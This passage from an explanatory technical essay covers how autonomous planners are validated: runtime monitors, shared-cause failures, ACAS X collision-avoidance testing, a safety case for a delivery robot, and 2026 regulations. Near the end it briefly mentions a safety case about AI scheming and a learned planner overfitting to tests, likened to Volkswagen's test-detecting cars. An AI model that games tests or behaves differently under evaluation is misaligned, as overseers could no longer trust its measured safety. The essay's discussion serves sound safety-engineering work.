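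However, "potentially unsafe" includes every unfamiliar scene, even if the car drove through it without trouble. A monitor that always raised the alarm would catch 100% of these cases, and Wang and colleagues give no rate of needless alarms for the combined system. Their results for the separate checks suggest it could be high. With the threshold set to catch 95% of at-fault collisions, the uncertainty check raised an alarm in 58% of runs without such a collision. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar scenes, the familiarity check accepted 61% of unfamiliar ones. Both checks did better than the alternatives.

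If the delivery robot's monitor had the same error rates as the uncertainty check, it would raise about 580 false alarms a day over 1,000 passes. Only about one alarm in 19,000 would precede a real contact.

An unfamiliar input can also be harmless. For example, a new advertisement on a bus shelter doesn't change where the robot should drive. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) argues that monitors should judge whether the whole decision system will perform badly. An alarm helps only if the machine has something safer to do, and the paper argues that engineers should design monitors together with the fallback.

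### When one cause defeats both layers

Suppose a planner fails once in 1,000 missions and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. As with the two sensors that low sun can blind at once, multiplying the rates gives one accident in a million missions only if the failures are independent. If a shared cause defeats both in 5% of planner failures, the rate is

$$0.001\times(0.05+0.95\times0.001)\approx5.1\times10^{-5},$$

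or 51 per million. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other failures lowers this only to about 50. Cutting the shared causes from 5% to 1% lowers it to 11.

REDOUBT can fail for the same reasons as the planner because it relies on the planner's representation of the scene. If that representation omits a pedestrian, the scene may look familiar and the path clear. A bumper switch or a separate radar would not share this fault, although it could share others, such as a power failure or a wrong assumption about how people move.

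To keep contacts within the operator's limit, the delivery robot's emergency brake must fail no more than about once in every 12,000 times it is needed. If 1% of the planner's failures had a cause that also made the brake fail, the contact rate would be more than 100 times the limit.

Collecting direct evidence that the monitor fails independently of the planner takes many missions. Showing with 95% confidence that shared causes account for less than 5% of planner failures requires 59 planner failures, all caught by the monitor, or about 59,000 missions at one failure per 1,000. Injecting faults is faster, but the faults need realistic causes. Reversing the steering command, as Jäger and colleagues did, leaves the sensors and the monitor intact, so it cannot reveal a cause that would make both the planner and the monitor fail.

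### Testing the protection itself

An evaluator can look for missed interventions by injecting faults and searching for disturbances that make the protected system fail. The faults should include blinded sensors, late messages and a frozen processor. Runs should start near the edge of the safe region, where a small prediction error matters most.

The evaluator can find needless interventions by saving the state at each one and rerunning the simulation from there with the monitor off. An intervention was needless if the planner would have stayed safe across the range of plausible behaviour by other people.

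Reducing a monitor's false alarms often makes it miss more hazards. Jäger and colleagues used a monitor that estimates how sharply the path curves. Using few points on the path made the estimate noisy and triggered needless interventions, but using many could hide a sharp bend. They chose the larger number for the real robot and still saw at least one false alarm, which lasted a single cycle, after the path planner redrew the route.

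Switching back and forth between the planner and emergency braking can use up the safety margin. Suppose the car that began braking at 10 m uses the same test to decide when to return control to the planner. It would return control at 2.8 m/s, the planner would hold that speed for one cycle, and the monitor would brake again. The car would stop 0.11 m from the obstacle instead of 0.67 m. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means returning control only when the state is well inside the safe region. An evaluator should count switches per mission and add sensor noise near the boundary, where repeated switching is most likely.

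Some states have no working backup. The evaluator can map them by running the backup on its own from many starting states and comparing the results with the claimed safe region. A filter that relies on optimisation also needs a default response for when it finds no solution or runs out of time. Learned filters need particular care because the backup may take the machine to states that the planner rarely visits. In *FAITH* (2026), a learned filter became less safe when its training data left out the backup controller's runs.

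### Whether protection reduces testing of the planner

Arguably, the planner needs less testing when the system has a verified backup and a working monitor, because the safety argument no longer depends on the planner. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that one filter can supervise a conventional planner, a learned policy or a person without changing any of them. This is very useful when developers update the planner every few weeks, because much of their evidence about the unchanged monitor and backup still applies.

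But the same paper adds that the guarantee holds only while the filter's model, uncertainty assumptions and safe set are valid. When those fail, the planner's quality matters again. In the example with shared causes, a planner that fails ten times as often causes ten times as many accidents if the monitor's performance stays the same. A new planner may also take the machine into conditions where the monitor performs worse. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most runtime filters check local safety, such as avoiding collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

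Protection can reasonably replace a proof about the planner, which is often unattainable, but developers still have to measure how often the planner needs the backup and why, because the accident rate depends on both. They should therefore test each new version in simulation with the protection switched off as well as on. A run that looks safe with protection on may have depended on the backup. If a new version needs the backup more often than the previous one did, that is a warning sign even if the backup works every time.

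## How the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X was validated

Airliners carry a separate system for when air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. It tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off, usually in the last minute before a possible collision. Today's standard system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), follows hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), is a probabilistic planner.

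*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes both TCAS and ACAS X. TCAS assumes that the two aircraft will keep their current velocities and that the pilot will respond after five seconds. It projects a climb and a descent, picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, and issues the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both pilots respond. But it issues many needless alerts in crowded airspace, and changing one of its rules can affect the others in ways that are hard to predict.

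### From a decision model to a table

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs. For vertical advisories, the state has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The time variable reduces all horizontal motion to one number, which keeps the table small.

A Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends at random on the present state and action, describes what can happen next. The other aircraft accelerates at random, with a Gaussian distribution, and the pilot responds after a random delay. The designers attach a large cost to a collision and small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The expected cost of advisory $a$ in state $s$ is then

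$$J(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}J(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and $s'$ the next state. The computation starts at the moment when horizontal separation is lost, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. A 2015 version of the table had about 39 million points. The aircraft's computer only has to look up the nearest ones and interpolate, so it does no planning against a deadline.

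The computer can't determine the exact state because its sensors are noisy. The tracking software therefore supplies a set of weighted possible states, and ACAS X averages the table's costs over them. In this invented example, the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, and the tracker can't determine whether it is slightly above or below.

| Advisory | Cost if the other aircraft is above | Cost if it is below | Average at 60% above | Average at 95% above |
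|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 60 | 8 | 39.2 | 57.4 |
| Descend | 8 | 60 | 28.8 | 10.6 |
| None yet | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At 60% the best choice is to wait, and at 95% it is to descend. A known weakness of the averaging is that the table's values assume the state will be known exactly from the next second on, so the method ignores the benefit of any action that would improve the sensors' view. This matters little for an airliner, whose tracking improves whether or not it manoeuvres, but it would matter for a delivery robot that could see behind a parked van by moving out.

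### Fifteen months of tuning

The designers had to choose how heavily to penalize a needless alert relative to a collision, since physics does not determine this. They set the penalties, built a table from them, simulated many encounters, measured the collision risk and the number of alerts, and then adjusted the penalties or the logic. Katz and colleagues put the length of this cycle at 15 months. To save computing time, the designers used surrogate models, which are statistical approximations that predict how a new setting would perform. They also had to find a balance that regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations would accept.

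The planner's own test results thus helped shape its objective. This is sensible, but after so many rounds a table may overfit the encounters used to tune it, so an evaluator needs other evidence.

### Stress tests and proofs on prototypes

Some of that evidence came from attempts to make the prototypes fail. Lee and colleagues obtained several prototypes from the FAA and applied adaptive stress testing, the search for likely failures described earlier, to encounters with two and three aircraft. They reported the near-collisions they found to the developers. They also ran differential stress tests, with TCAS as the baseline, to find failures that only the new system has. Knowing about these failures is especially useful to a regulator deciding whether the new system should replace TCAS.

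Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, used proof instead of search. For each of 16 vertical advisories, they worked out a safe region, the set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory avoids a near-collision. A near-collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They proved these regions correct with a theorem prover, then compared them with the advisories at the table's grid points. Part of the table proved safe. Elsewhere they found counterexamples, situations in which following the table could lead to a near-collision, and reported them to the development team.

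The regions depend heavily on how the pilot responds. Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. The proof assumes the pilot accelerates at a quarter of gravity once they respond. Gaining 100 feet then takes 5.6 seconds if the pilot responds instantly and 10.6 seconds if they first fly level for five seconds. But the proof also covers a pilot who spends those five seconds accelerating downwards at a third of gravity, who would need about 30 seconds to gain the same height. An advisory issued 20 seconds ahead would therefore not meet the proof's conditions for safety, even though it would protect a pilot who flew level before responding.

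The proof rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if followed forever, even if ACAS X would have strengthened or reversed it in time. A counterexample is therefore a reason to investigate and may not be a fault. The proof is less strict in other respects, because it assumes perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies in a straight line, and it leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes near the ground. It does not measure how often any of these situations arises.

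### Thirty billion flight hours of encounters

To estimate frequencies, evaluators need an encounter model, a probability distribution over the ways two aircraft come close. The largest published comparison for European traffic is the *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that supports air traffic management across Europe. ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X for airliners.

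EUROCONTROL started with more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries. At the rate it found in simulation, those recordings would contain only one or two near-collisions, too few to measure safety by replaying them. EUROCONTROL instead fitted a model to 22,876 recorded encounters in which the aircraft passed within half a nautical mile horizontally. The model generates new encounters in which speeds, turns and climbs vary together as they do in the recordings. It then sets the horizontal miss distance to less than 500 feet, on the reasoning that when aircraft come within half a nautical mile, a wider miss is a matter of luck. This means every simulated encounter can become a near-collision if the vertical manoeuvre goes wrong.

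Like importance sampling, this concentrates computing time on the dangerous cases. The nine million encounters represented about 30 billion flight hours, or roughly 400 years of the world's present jet traffic. EUROCONTROL removed the effect of any TCAS advisories from the recordings before building the model. Otherwise the simulated aircraft would have begun to avoid each other before either system issued advice, a problem that also arises with replayed pedestrians.

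Both systems then ran on the same encounters. The simulated pilot waited five seconds, then accelerated at 0.25 g to a steady 1,500 feet per minute. The percentages in the first two rows below come from runs without sensor noise and are shares of the near-collisions that would have happened without a collision-avoidance system.

| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions left, all encounters | 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% |
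| Near-collisions left, both aircraft equipped | under 0.2% | under 0.2% |
| Advisories in recorded encounters | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close recorded encounters that triggered an advisory | 97% | 85% |

EUROCONTROL estimated that ACAS Xa lowered the risk relative to TCAS II by 24% if the other aircraft broadcast its satellite position and by 16% if it did not. Nearly all of that reduction came from encounters with unequipped aircraft. Without any collision-avoidance system, the simulation contained 3,835 near-collisions, about 2,280 of them between two aircraft that would both otherwise be equipped. Either system left only about 4 of those 2,280, with no significant difference between the two systems. TCAS II left about 188 near-collisions overall, so about 184 involved an unequipped aircraft.

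When both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system but one pilot ignored it, ACAS Xa lowered the collision risk by up to 47%. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories in recorded encounters.

### Where ACAS Xa did worse

EUROCONTROL looked for measures on which ACAS Xa was worse than TCAS II, and found several. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II was safer when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system. EUROCONTROL needed 6.6 million simulated encounters in that band alone to show this, because both systems rarely fail there. It traced the difference to vertical chases, in which both aircraft climb or descend together. ACAS Xa sometimes told a pilot to level off after crossing the other aircraft's altitude, which could create a near-collision that would not otherwise have happened. The loss was at most about a tenth of the overall benefit.

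The recordings also contained 86 very close encounters, which near airports means within half a nautical mile and 400 feet. ACAS Xa issued no corrective advisory in 13 of them, while TCAS II issued none in 2. ACAS Xa therefore issued corrective advisories in 85% of these encounters, below the guideline of at least 95% that the European research programme SESAR had set in 2015 and listed among the requirements ACAS Xa must meet without exception. Working groups from the American and European standards bodies accepted the shortfall in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk. EUROCONTROL adds that the missed encounters all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and that the safety simulations showed no resulting harm. The argument is reasonable, but it replaces a criterion fixed in advance with a judgement made after seeing the results, and it depends on the encounter model being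 right.

The recordings give some reason to doubt that. For alerts and deviations, EUROCONTROL used a second model that includes wider misses, and compared its results with the recorded encounters. The model predicted a 45% fall in advisories, while the recordings showed a 60% fall. It also predicted 24% fewer encounters in which an aircraft departed from its path by more than 300 feet vertically, whereas the recordings showed 39% more. EUROCONTROL trusts the recordings when the two disagree. Near-collisions are too rare in the recordings for a similar check, so the main safety result depends on a model that nobody can test directly against real near-collisions.

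An encounter model can also leave out a whole type of accident. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its previous encounter model did not adequately account for such cases. Researchers later built a separate model for them, in which ACAS Xa was more than three times as safe as TCAS II. The new European model also has limitations. It contains no encounters with three aircraft, because there were too few recordings to model them, and its structure is adapted from an American model.

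### Pilots and sensors

Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, objects that validation has relied on large sets of encounters but given only limited attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots. Judging by the figures for TCAS, pilot behavior could matter greatly. If an aircraft whose pilot ignores advisories is about as well protected as an unequipped one, TCAS reduces its risk by a factor of 8 instead of 62. The remaining risk is then almost eight times as high, a far bigger change than the 16 to 47% difference between TCAS and ACAS X.

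Suppose one pilot ignores the advisory in 10% of encounters between equipped aircraft. The share of near-collisions left is

$$0.9\times\frac1{62}+0.1\times\frac18\approx2.7\%,$$

and almost half of it comes from that 10%. Real pilots do not reliably comply. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar recordings from core European airspace for EUROCONTROL and concluded that pilots often do not fly advisories correctly. They also found aircraft that operate daily with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic warnings.

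EUROCONTROL's simulations covered a pilot who responds as prescribed and one who does not respond. Neither case represents a pilot who responds late, weakly or in the wrong direction. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) describes a "typical" pilot model, used in some European validation work, with a broader range of responses based on real behaviour. The non-responding pilot is arguably the most informative case for comparing the two systems, because the advantage of ACAS Xa is largest there.

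Sensor errors can change which system looks safer. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, the noise-free simulations showed no significant difference between ACAS Xa and TCAS II across all encounter types combined. With sensor noise, and with other aircraft not broadcasting their satellite position, EUROCONTROL estimated that ACAS Xa was 39% worse than TCAS II, with 94% confidence. The simulated noise was the maximum the standard allows, so the real disadvantage is probably smaller.

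### Flight tests, approval and service

Flight tests served mainly to check the simulations and to find out whether pilots would accept the alerts. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters, in which the aircraft always kept a safe distance, and used the data to correct their simulation tools. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months. That trial could not measure collision risk, but it led to changes in the traffic warnings and the tracking software, even after years of simulation.

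In February 2020 the FAA issued the technical standard that manufacturers must meet. Standards bodies publish the logic as computer code, with required tests, so that every manufacturer's product should give the same advice. EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1*, an amendment to the European standard, corrects problems found in the first implementations. The International Civil Aviation Organization now accepts ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS II, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has drawn up rules that let operators carry either. EASA describes ACAS Xa as the only variant of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS II in European airspace.

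Collision statistics will probably never confirm the estimated safety gain. Jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or one every nine years at present traffic levels. Detecting a 20% improvement from so few events would take thousands of years. The service record since the 1990s is also for TCAS, not ACAS X. TCAS worked as intended but did not prevent the collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025. Katz and colleagues see that accident as a reason to finish ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters.

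Operators can learn from service how often ACAS Xa gives advice and whether the advice makes sense. ACAS Xa and TCAS II both broadcast every advisory automatically, so researchers on the ground can collect them. EUROCONTROL wants this monitoring to continue throughout ACAS Xa's life, partly because developers tested its tracking software on only tens of thousands of flight hours, compared with billions for the lookup table. Two recent faults in the tracking software of TCAS II products took more than a year to find and correct, despite careful validation.

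### What other planners can borrow

Much of the method would work for the delivery robot. Its evaluator could build an encounter model from recorded passes, removing the effects of the earlier robot's behaviour where possible. The evaluator could then run the old and new planners through the same simulated passes and look for conditions in which the new planner does worse. Another trial could include people who do not behave as the planner expects, the counterpart of pilots who ignore advisories.

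The table is much harder to copy. With one pedestrian, the robot needs at least five variables: the pedestrian's relative position and velocity, each in two directions, and its own speed. At 20 values each, that makes 3.2 million points, fewer than ACAS X has. Every further pedestrian adds four variables and multiplies the number of points by 160,000. ACAS X avoids this growth by looking up each aircraft separately and choosing the advisory whose worst penalty across all of them is lowest. This can fail when one aircraft is on the left and another is equally close on the right, because turning either way is penalized equally and the system does nothing. Fewer than 1% of advisories involve two other aircraft at once, but a robot on a busy pavement would face several people on most passes.

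Jeannin and colleagues could compare their proof with the table's grid points because the designers had computed all the advice in advance and there were only 16 possible advisories. A planner that chooses new speeds and steering angles 20 times a second can't be checked this way because it has no precomputed table.

ACAS X could also be compared with an existing system, TCAS II. EUROCONTROL needed to show only that ACAS X was at least as safe overall, and errors in the encounter model partly cancel when both systems are tested on the same encounters. The developers of a first delivery robot have to show that its contact rate is low enough in absolute terms, so errors in their model directly affect the estimated rate. They also don't have decades of radar data. They can record pedestrians, but recordings made before the robot is deployed don't show how pedestrians react to it.

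Pilots make validation harder because they may hesitate or disobey, so the evaluator has to model their responses. A robot carries out its own commands, so its evaluator needs no such model. Some airliners already have this advantage because the autopilot flies TCAS advisories. But pilots also make validation easier because they can refuse an advisory that is plainly wrong, such as one that would take the aircraft towards high ground. The delivery robot has nobody on board to do this, so its planner or a separate monitor has to catch the error.

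## Deciding whether to deploy

The delivery robot's developers need a safety case to show that its contact rate is low enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### A short safety case for the delivery robot

The top claim is that the robot touches pedestrians at most 2.7 times per billion passes within its operating domain: one district, pavements at least 4 m wide, less than 2 mm of rain an hour, and a top speed of 1.5 m/s. Five claims support it.

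| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stays in its operating domain | Tests of its rain sensor and map | The map of pavement widths is current | A log shows it driving in heavy rain |
| Without the emergency brake, contact would occur on at most 3.2 in 100,000 passes | Recorded forecast errors; simulation | Recorded pedestrians behave like future ones | Passes rated very safe have too many close approaches |
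| The brake fails at most once in 12,000 uses | Staged emergencies; the stopping proof | The robot slows at 1.6 m/s² or more | A stop on a slippery surface takes too long |
| The planner and brake fail independently | Study of common causes; injected faults | They share no sensor or power supply | Low sun blinds the sensors of both |
| The operator would notice if any of this changed | Drills; checks of the logs | The robot records every contact | A pedestrian reports a contact missing from the log |

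The planner and brake rates multiply to give the top claim only if the two fail independently.

Engineers call a finding that undermines a claim a defeater. Wet leaves are a defeater for the brake claim because they can stay wet long after the rain has stopped, and the robot slows at only 1 m/s² on them. The developers could exclude leafy streets from the domain or cut the top speed to 1.1 m/s, so that the robot would stop in 0.61 m even on leaves. If they do neither, the claim fails. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws general advice from a review of a safety case for a different kind of AI system. It likewise states that nobody can accept the residual risk while a defeater remains unmitigated. It also advises reviewers to judge for themselves which parts of a case are weakest before they read the developer's opinion.

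### Evidence that shares a simulator

Several tests that use the same simulated pedestrians can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a robot is safe, and the robot then passes three tests. A safe robot always passes each test, and an unsafe one passes each 10% of the time. If the tests err independently, the odds rise to 1,000 to 1 in favour of safety. But suppose an unsafe robot passes the first test only because the simulated pedestrians are too well behaved. If the other two tests use the same pedestrians, it will pass those too, so the odds stay at the 10 to 1 reached after the first test.

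The reviewer should list the simulator, disturbance model and recordings behind each piece of evidence, then check which claims would still have support if each shared item were wrong. The delivery robot's simulated contact rate, its failure search and its closed-loop calibration check might all assume that pedestrians deviate with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the true figure is higher, all three understate the risk. Recordings from another season would provide partly independent evidence, as would a pedestrian model built by a separate team from its own data. Without either, the safety case should use the highest contact rate that any plausible setting gives.

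### The release decision

The operator can then decide in this order:

1. Confirm the operating domain by comparing the planned routes, hours and weather with the conditions in the tests. A street with a 3 m pavement is outside the domain, however well the robot did elsewhere.
2. Compare the upper confidence bound on the risk with the limit. The best estimate is not enough.
3. Examine every known failure. Each one needs a tested correction, an operating restriction, or a named person's written acceptance of the remaining risk.
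4. Set exposure limits, such as the number of robots and the length of the trial.
5. Name who can stop operation. At least one of these people should have no delivery targets to meet, and should be able to stop the fleet on suspicion alone.
6. Fix the triggers for withdrawal, in numbers where possible.

Using the upper bound on the failure rate instead of the observed rate can reverse a decision. Suppose the limit is one failure in 12,000 emergencies, and the brake failed once in 30,000 staged ones. After a single failure, the 95% upper bound is 4.74 divided by the number of tests, or about one in 6,300. That is above the limit, although the observed rate is well below it.

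| Basis | Contacts without the brake, per 100,000 passes | Brake failures | Contacts per billion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 3.2 | 1 in 30,000 | 1.1 |
| Upper bound for the brake | 3.2 | 1 in 6,300 | 5.1 |
| Upper bounds for brake and planner | 5.9 | 1 in 6,300 | 9.3 |
| **Limit** | | | **2.7** |

The planner's bound accounts for the uncertainty from sampling 1,000 pedestrians, assuming that their deviations are Gaussian. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The best estimate is well below the limit, but the data are compatible with a rate more than three times the limit.

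Another 27,000 emergencies without a brake failure would lower the upper bound on the brake's failure rate to one in 12,000. If the developers repair the fault instead, the earlier tests no longer count, and the new brake needs about 36,000 tests without a failure to reach the same bound. Neither is enough if the planner's rate is at its own upper bound, because the brake must then fail no more than once in about 22,000 uses.

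A small trial might still be defensible, because total harm depends on exposure as well as the contact rate. Ten robots would make 900,000 passes in 90 days, and at 9.3 contacts per billion passes they would have less than a 1% chance of touching anyone. A hundred robots running for a year would have a 29% chance. The operator should set the risk budget for a trial before seeing the results. Otherwise, the operator could justify deploying any robot that misses its limit by calling the deployment a trial.

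The operator can use the same arithmetic to decide when to withdraw the robots. If the robots met the limit, the chance of a contact during the 90 days would be 0.24%, so a single contact should end the trial. The operator can also replay each brake activation in simulation and count those that were needed. The planner's forecast implies about ten a month for ten robots, with about a 0.2% chance of 20 or more, so a monthly count of 20 can serve as a second trigger. If the true risk were 37 in 100,000, the count would reach 20 within a week. But if the risk had only doubled, the count would stay below 20 in more than half of months, so the operator also needs more sensitive checks.

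### Updates, sensors and new streets

A change to the robot or its surroundings removes the support for some claims and leaves others intact.

| Change | Evidence that usually still applies | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained pedestrian predictor | Braking tests; stopping proof | Calibration; failure search; decision times; how often the robot needs the brake |
| New camera | Braking tests; recordings of how people move | Detection in low sun and rain; the simulator's camera model; causes shared with the brake |
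| New district | Decision times; most hardware tests | Pedestrian recordings; grip; domain checks; a new limited release |

After a change, developers can work out which evaluations to repeat by tracing each claim to its evidence and each piece of evidence to the parts it depends on. This works well for a new motor but less well for a retrained neural network, because training can change all the network's weights at once. An update meant to improve forecasts for children might worsen them for cyclists, so the developers have to treat the whole planner as changed.

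When evaluators cannot repeat everything immediately, they can rank the open doubts using the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). It considers how much each doubt could lower confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to settle. In a new district, pedestrian recordings should come early because people there may well walk differently, the planner's contact rate depends on how they walk, and a first comparison takes only a few days of recording.

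In the United States, medical device manufacturers can seek authorisation for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The maker of an insulin controller might use such a plan to retune a dosing parameter within a stated range. The plan cannot cover fixes for failures that nobody foresaw.

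### Monitoring after release

Contacts should be so rare that the operator has to watch for more common events. Near misses are useful if the operator defines them in advance and compares their number with the planner's predictions. In the earlier log, the planner predicted 73 approaches closer than 0.5 m for 10,000 passes, which ten robots make in a day.

A cumulative sum can detect a gradual drift in calibration. Suppose the true average is 73 close approaches a day at release. Each day the operator subtracts 78 from the observed count, adds the result to a running total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and investigates if it exceeds 50. If the average rises to 83, the total grows by about five a day and triggers an investigation after ten or eleven days on average. Investigating only after a single day with 99 or more close approaches would take about three weeks to detect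 the same rise and would cause more false alarms. These figures assume that days are independent, but bad weather or a street festival can raise the count for several days in a row, which is also worth investigating.

The operator should record the number of interventions per pass and the reason for each. If the number falls, the robot may have improved, or supervisors may have become less attentive. Reviewing a random sample of passes without interventions helps distinguish the two.

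Incident reports from the public can reveal events that the robot did not record. Suppose the logs contain 40 cases in which the robot blocked a wheelchair user, and the public reports ten, six of which are also in the logs. This suggests that the logs contain about 60% of all such cases, so the true total would be about 67. The estimate assumes that the public is equally likely to report a case whether or not it is in the logs. If the worst cases are more likely to appear in both the logs and the public reports, the true total is higher.

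### Rules in late 2026

The table compares rules for several kinds of safety-critical system. The driving rules cover road vehicles, so they would not apply directly to a pavement robot.

| Rules | Main evidence | Numerical risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN, automated driving (not yet in force) | Safety case, audited safety management, credible tests, monitoring | None; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver |
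| EU, automated driving | Safety concept, audit, scenario tests, credible simulation, reporting in service | Indicative only: one death per 10 million hours |
| Great Britain, automated driving (draft) | Careful and competent driving behaviour; yearly fleet assessment | None |
| US, automated driving | Manufacturer's own certification to general vehicle standards; crash reports | None |
| Machine learning in aviation | Ordinary certification, plus evidence about training data and performance on new data | Existing aircraft limits |
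| Adaptive medical devices in the US | Technical and often clinical evidence; optional plan for changes | No general limit; accuracy limits for some devices |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight | None |

A UN forum adopted two identical sets of rules for self-driving cars in June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that one set belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries accept each other's approvals. The other belongs to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, which is the only one of the two that the United States, Canada and China have joined. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the 1958 version, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

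Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison with a competent and careful driver, and favours no particular method. Two companies could therefore make the same claim using measures that are not comparable.

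The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines a safety argument with fixed scenarios. At speeds up to 60 km/h, a vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, it must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. When a visible road user cuts in, most vehicles must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

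$$\frac{v}{2\times6}+0.1+\frac{0.3}{2}\ \text{seconds},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second, 6 m/s² the braking deceleration, 0.1 s the delay before braking begins, and 0.3 s the time that the brakes take to reach full force. At 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 s.

The indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours is of little use as a test before release, because showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it takes 30 million hours without a death. To accumulate those hours, a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, the most of one type that a manufacturer can register in a year under the EU's small-series scheme, would have to drive ten hours a day for about five and a half years. The limit appears in a footnote, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

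In Great Britain, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes to judge vehicles by five kinds of behaviour: vehicle control, handling hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with others, and adapting to road conditions. Examiners can observe these behaviours before release, but not a very low crash rate. The department assumes that careful behaviour by each vehicle will produce an equally safe fleet, and its yearly fleet assessments would have to check this. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the full framework should be ready by late 2027.

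American manufacturers certify their own vehicles (Autonomy Global, *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*). Federal standards are written mainly for vehicles with human drivers, and NHTSA uses investigations and recalls to evaluate automated vehicles (Congressional Research Service, 2026). States add their own rules. When NHTSA warned developers in 2026 about vehicles that block ambulances or drive into emergency scenes, it asked them to propose solutions and set no performance standard (Holland & Knight, 2026). A transport bill that a House committee has passed would require manufacturers of autonomous trucks to produce a safety case (Eno Center for Transportation, *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, 2026).

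In aviation, EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that stop learning before they enter service. The agency asks developers to define the operating domain, show that the training data represent it, and show that the model works on new data. It opened consultation on its first detailed specifications in November 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap likewise separates fixed models from those that keep learning, and favours starting with low-risk uses to gain experience. Neither the guidance nor the roadmap explains how to show that a learned model causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion flight hours.

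The FDA requires manufacturers of glucose sensors that can feed data to automatic insulin pumps to show, with 95% confidence, that more than 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL are within 15 mg/dL of the true value. A sensor that was accurate on 87% of 200 independent readings would fail, because its lower confidence bound is about 83%. The requirement limits measurement error, but the manufacturer still has to work out how often a wrong reading would lead to a dangerous dose.

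The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in many products that EU safety law already covers. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own approval rules.

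### Fixed tests or safety cases

The best argument for fixed tests is that a manufacturer can't pass them by argument alone. The authority sets the same pass mark for every company in advance, and outsiders can compare the results. In a safety case, the manufacturer chooses the claims, the measures and much of the evidence. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case, but it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed dangers they should have found.

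No list of tests can cover every street, and a developer can tune a system to the list. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and limited their pollution properly only during it. A learned planner could overfit to a test without anyone intending to cheat. A child running at 3 m/s moves at 10.8 km/h, more than twice the pedestrian's speed in the EU's scenario for an unobstructed pedestrian. If children run in the operating domain, a safety case has to cover a child moving at that speed. A safety case can also require evidence about a new kind of machine before regulators have written a test for it.

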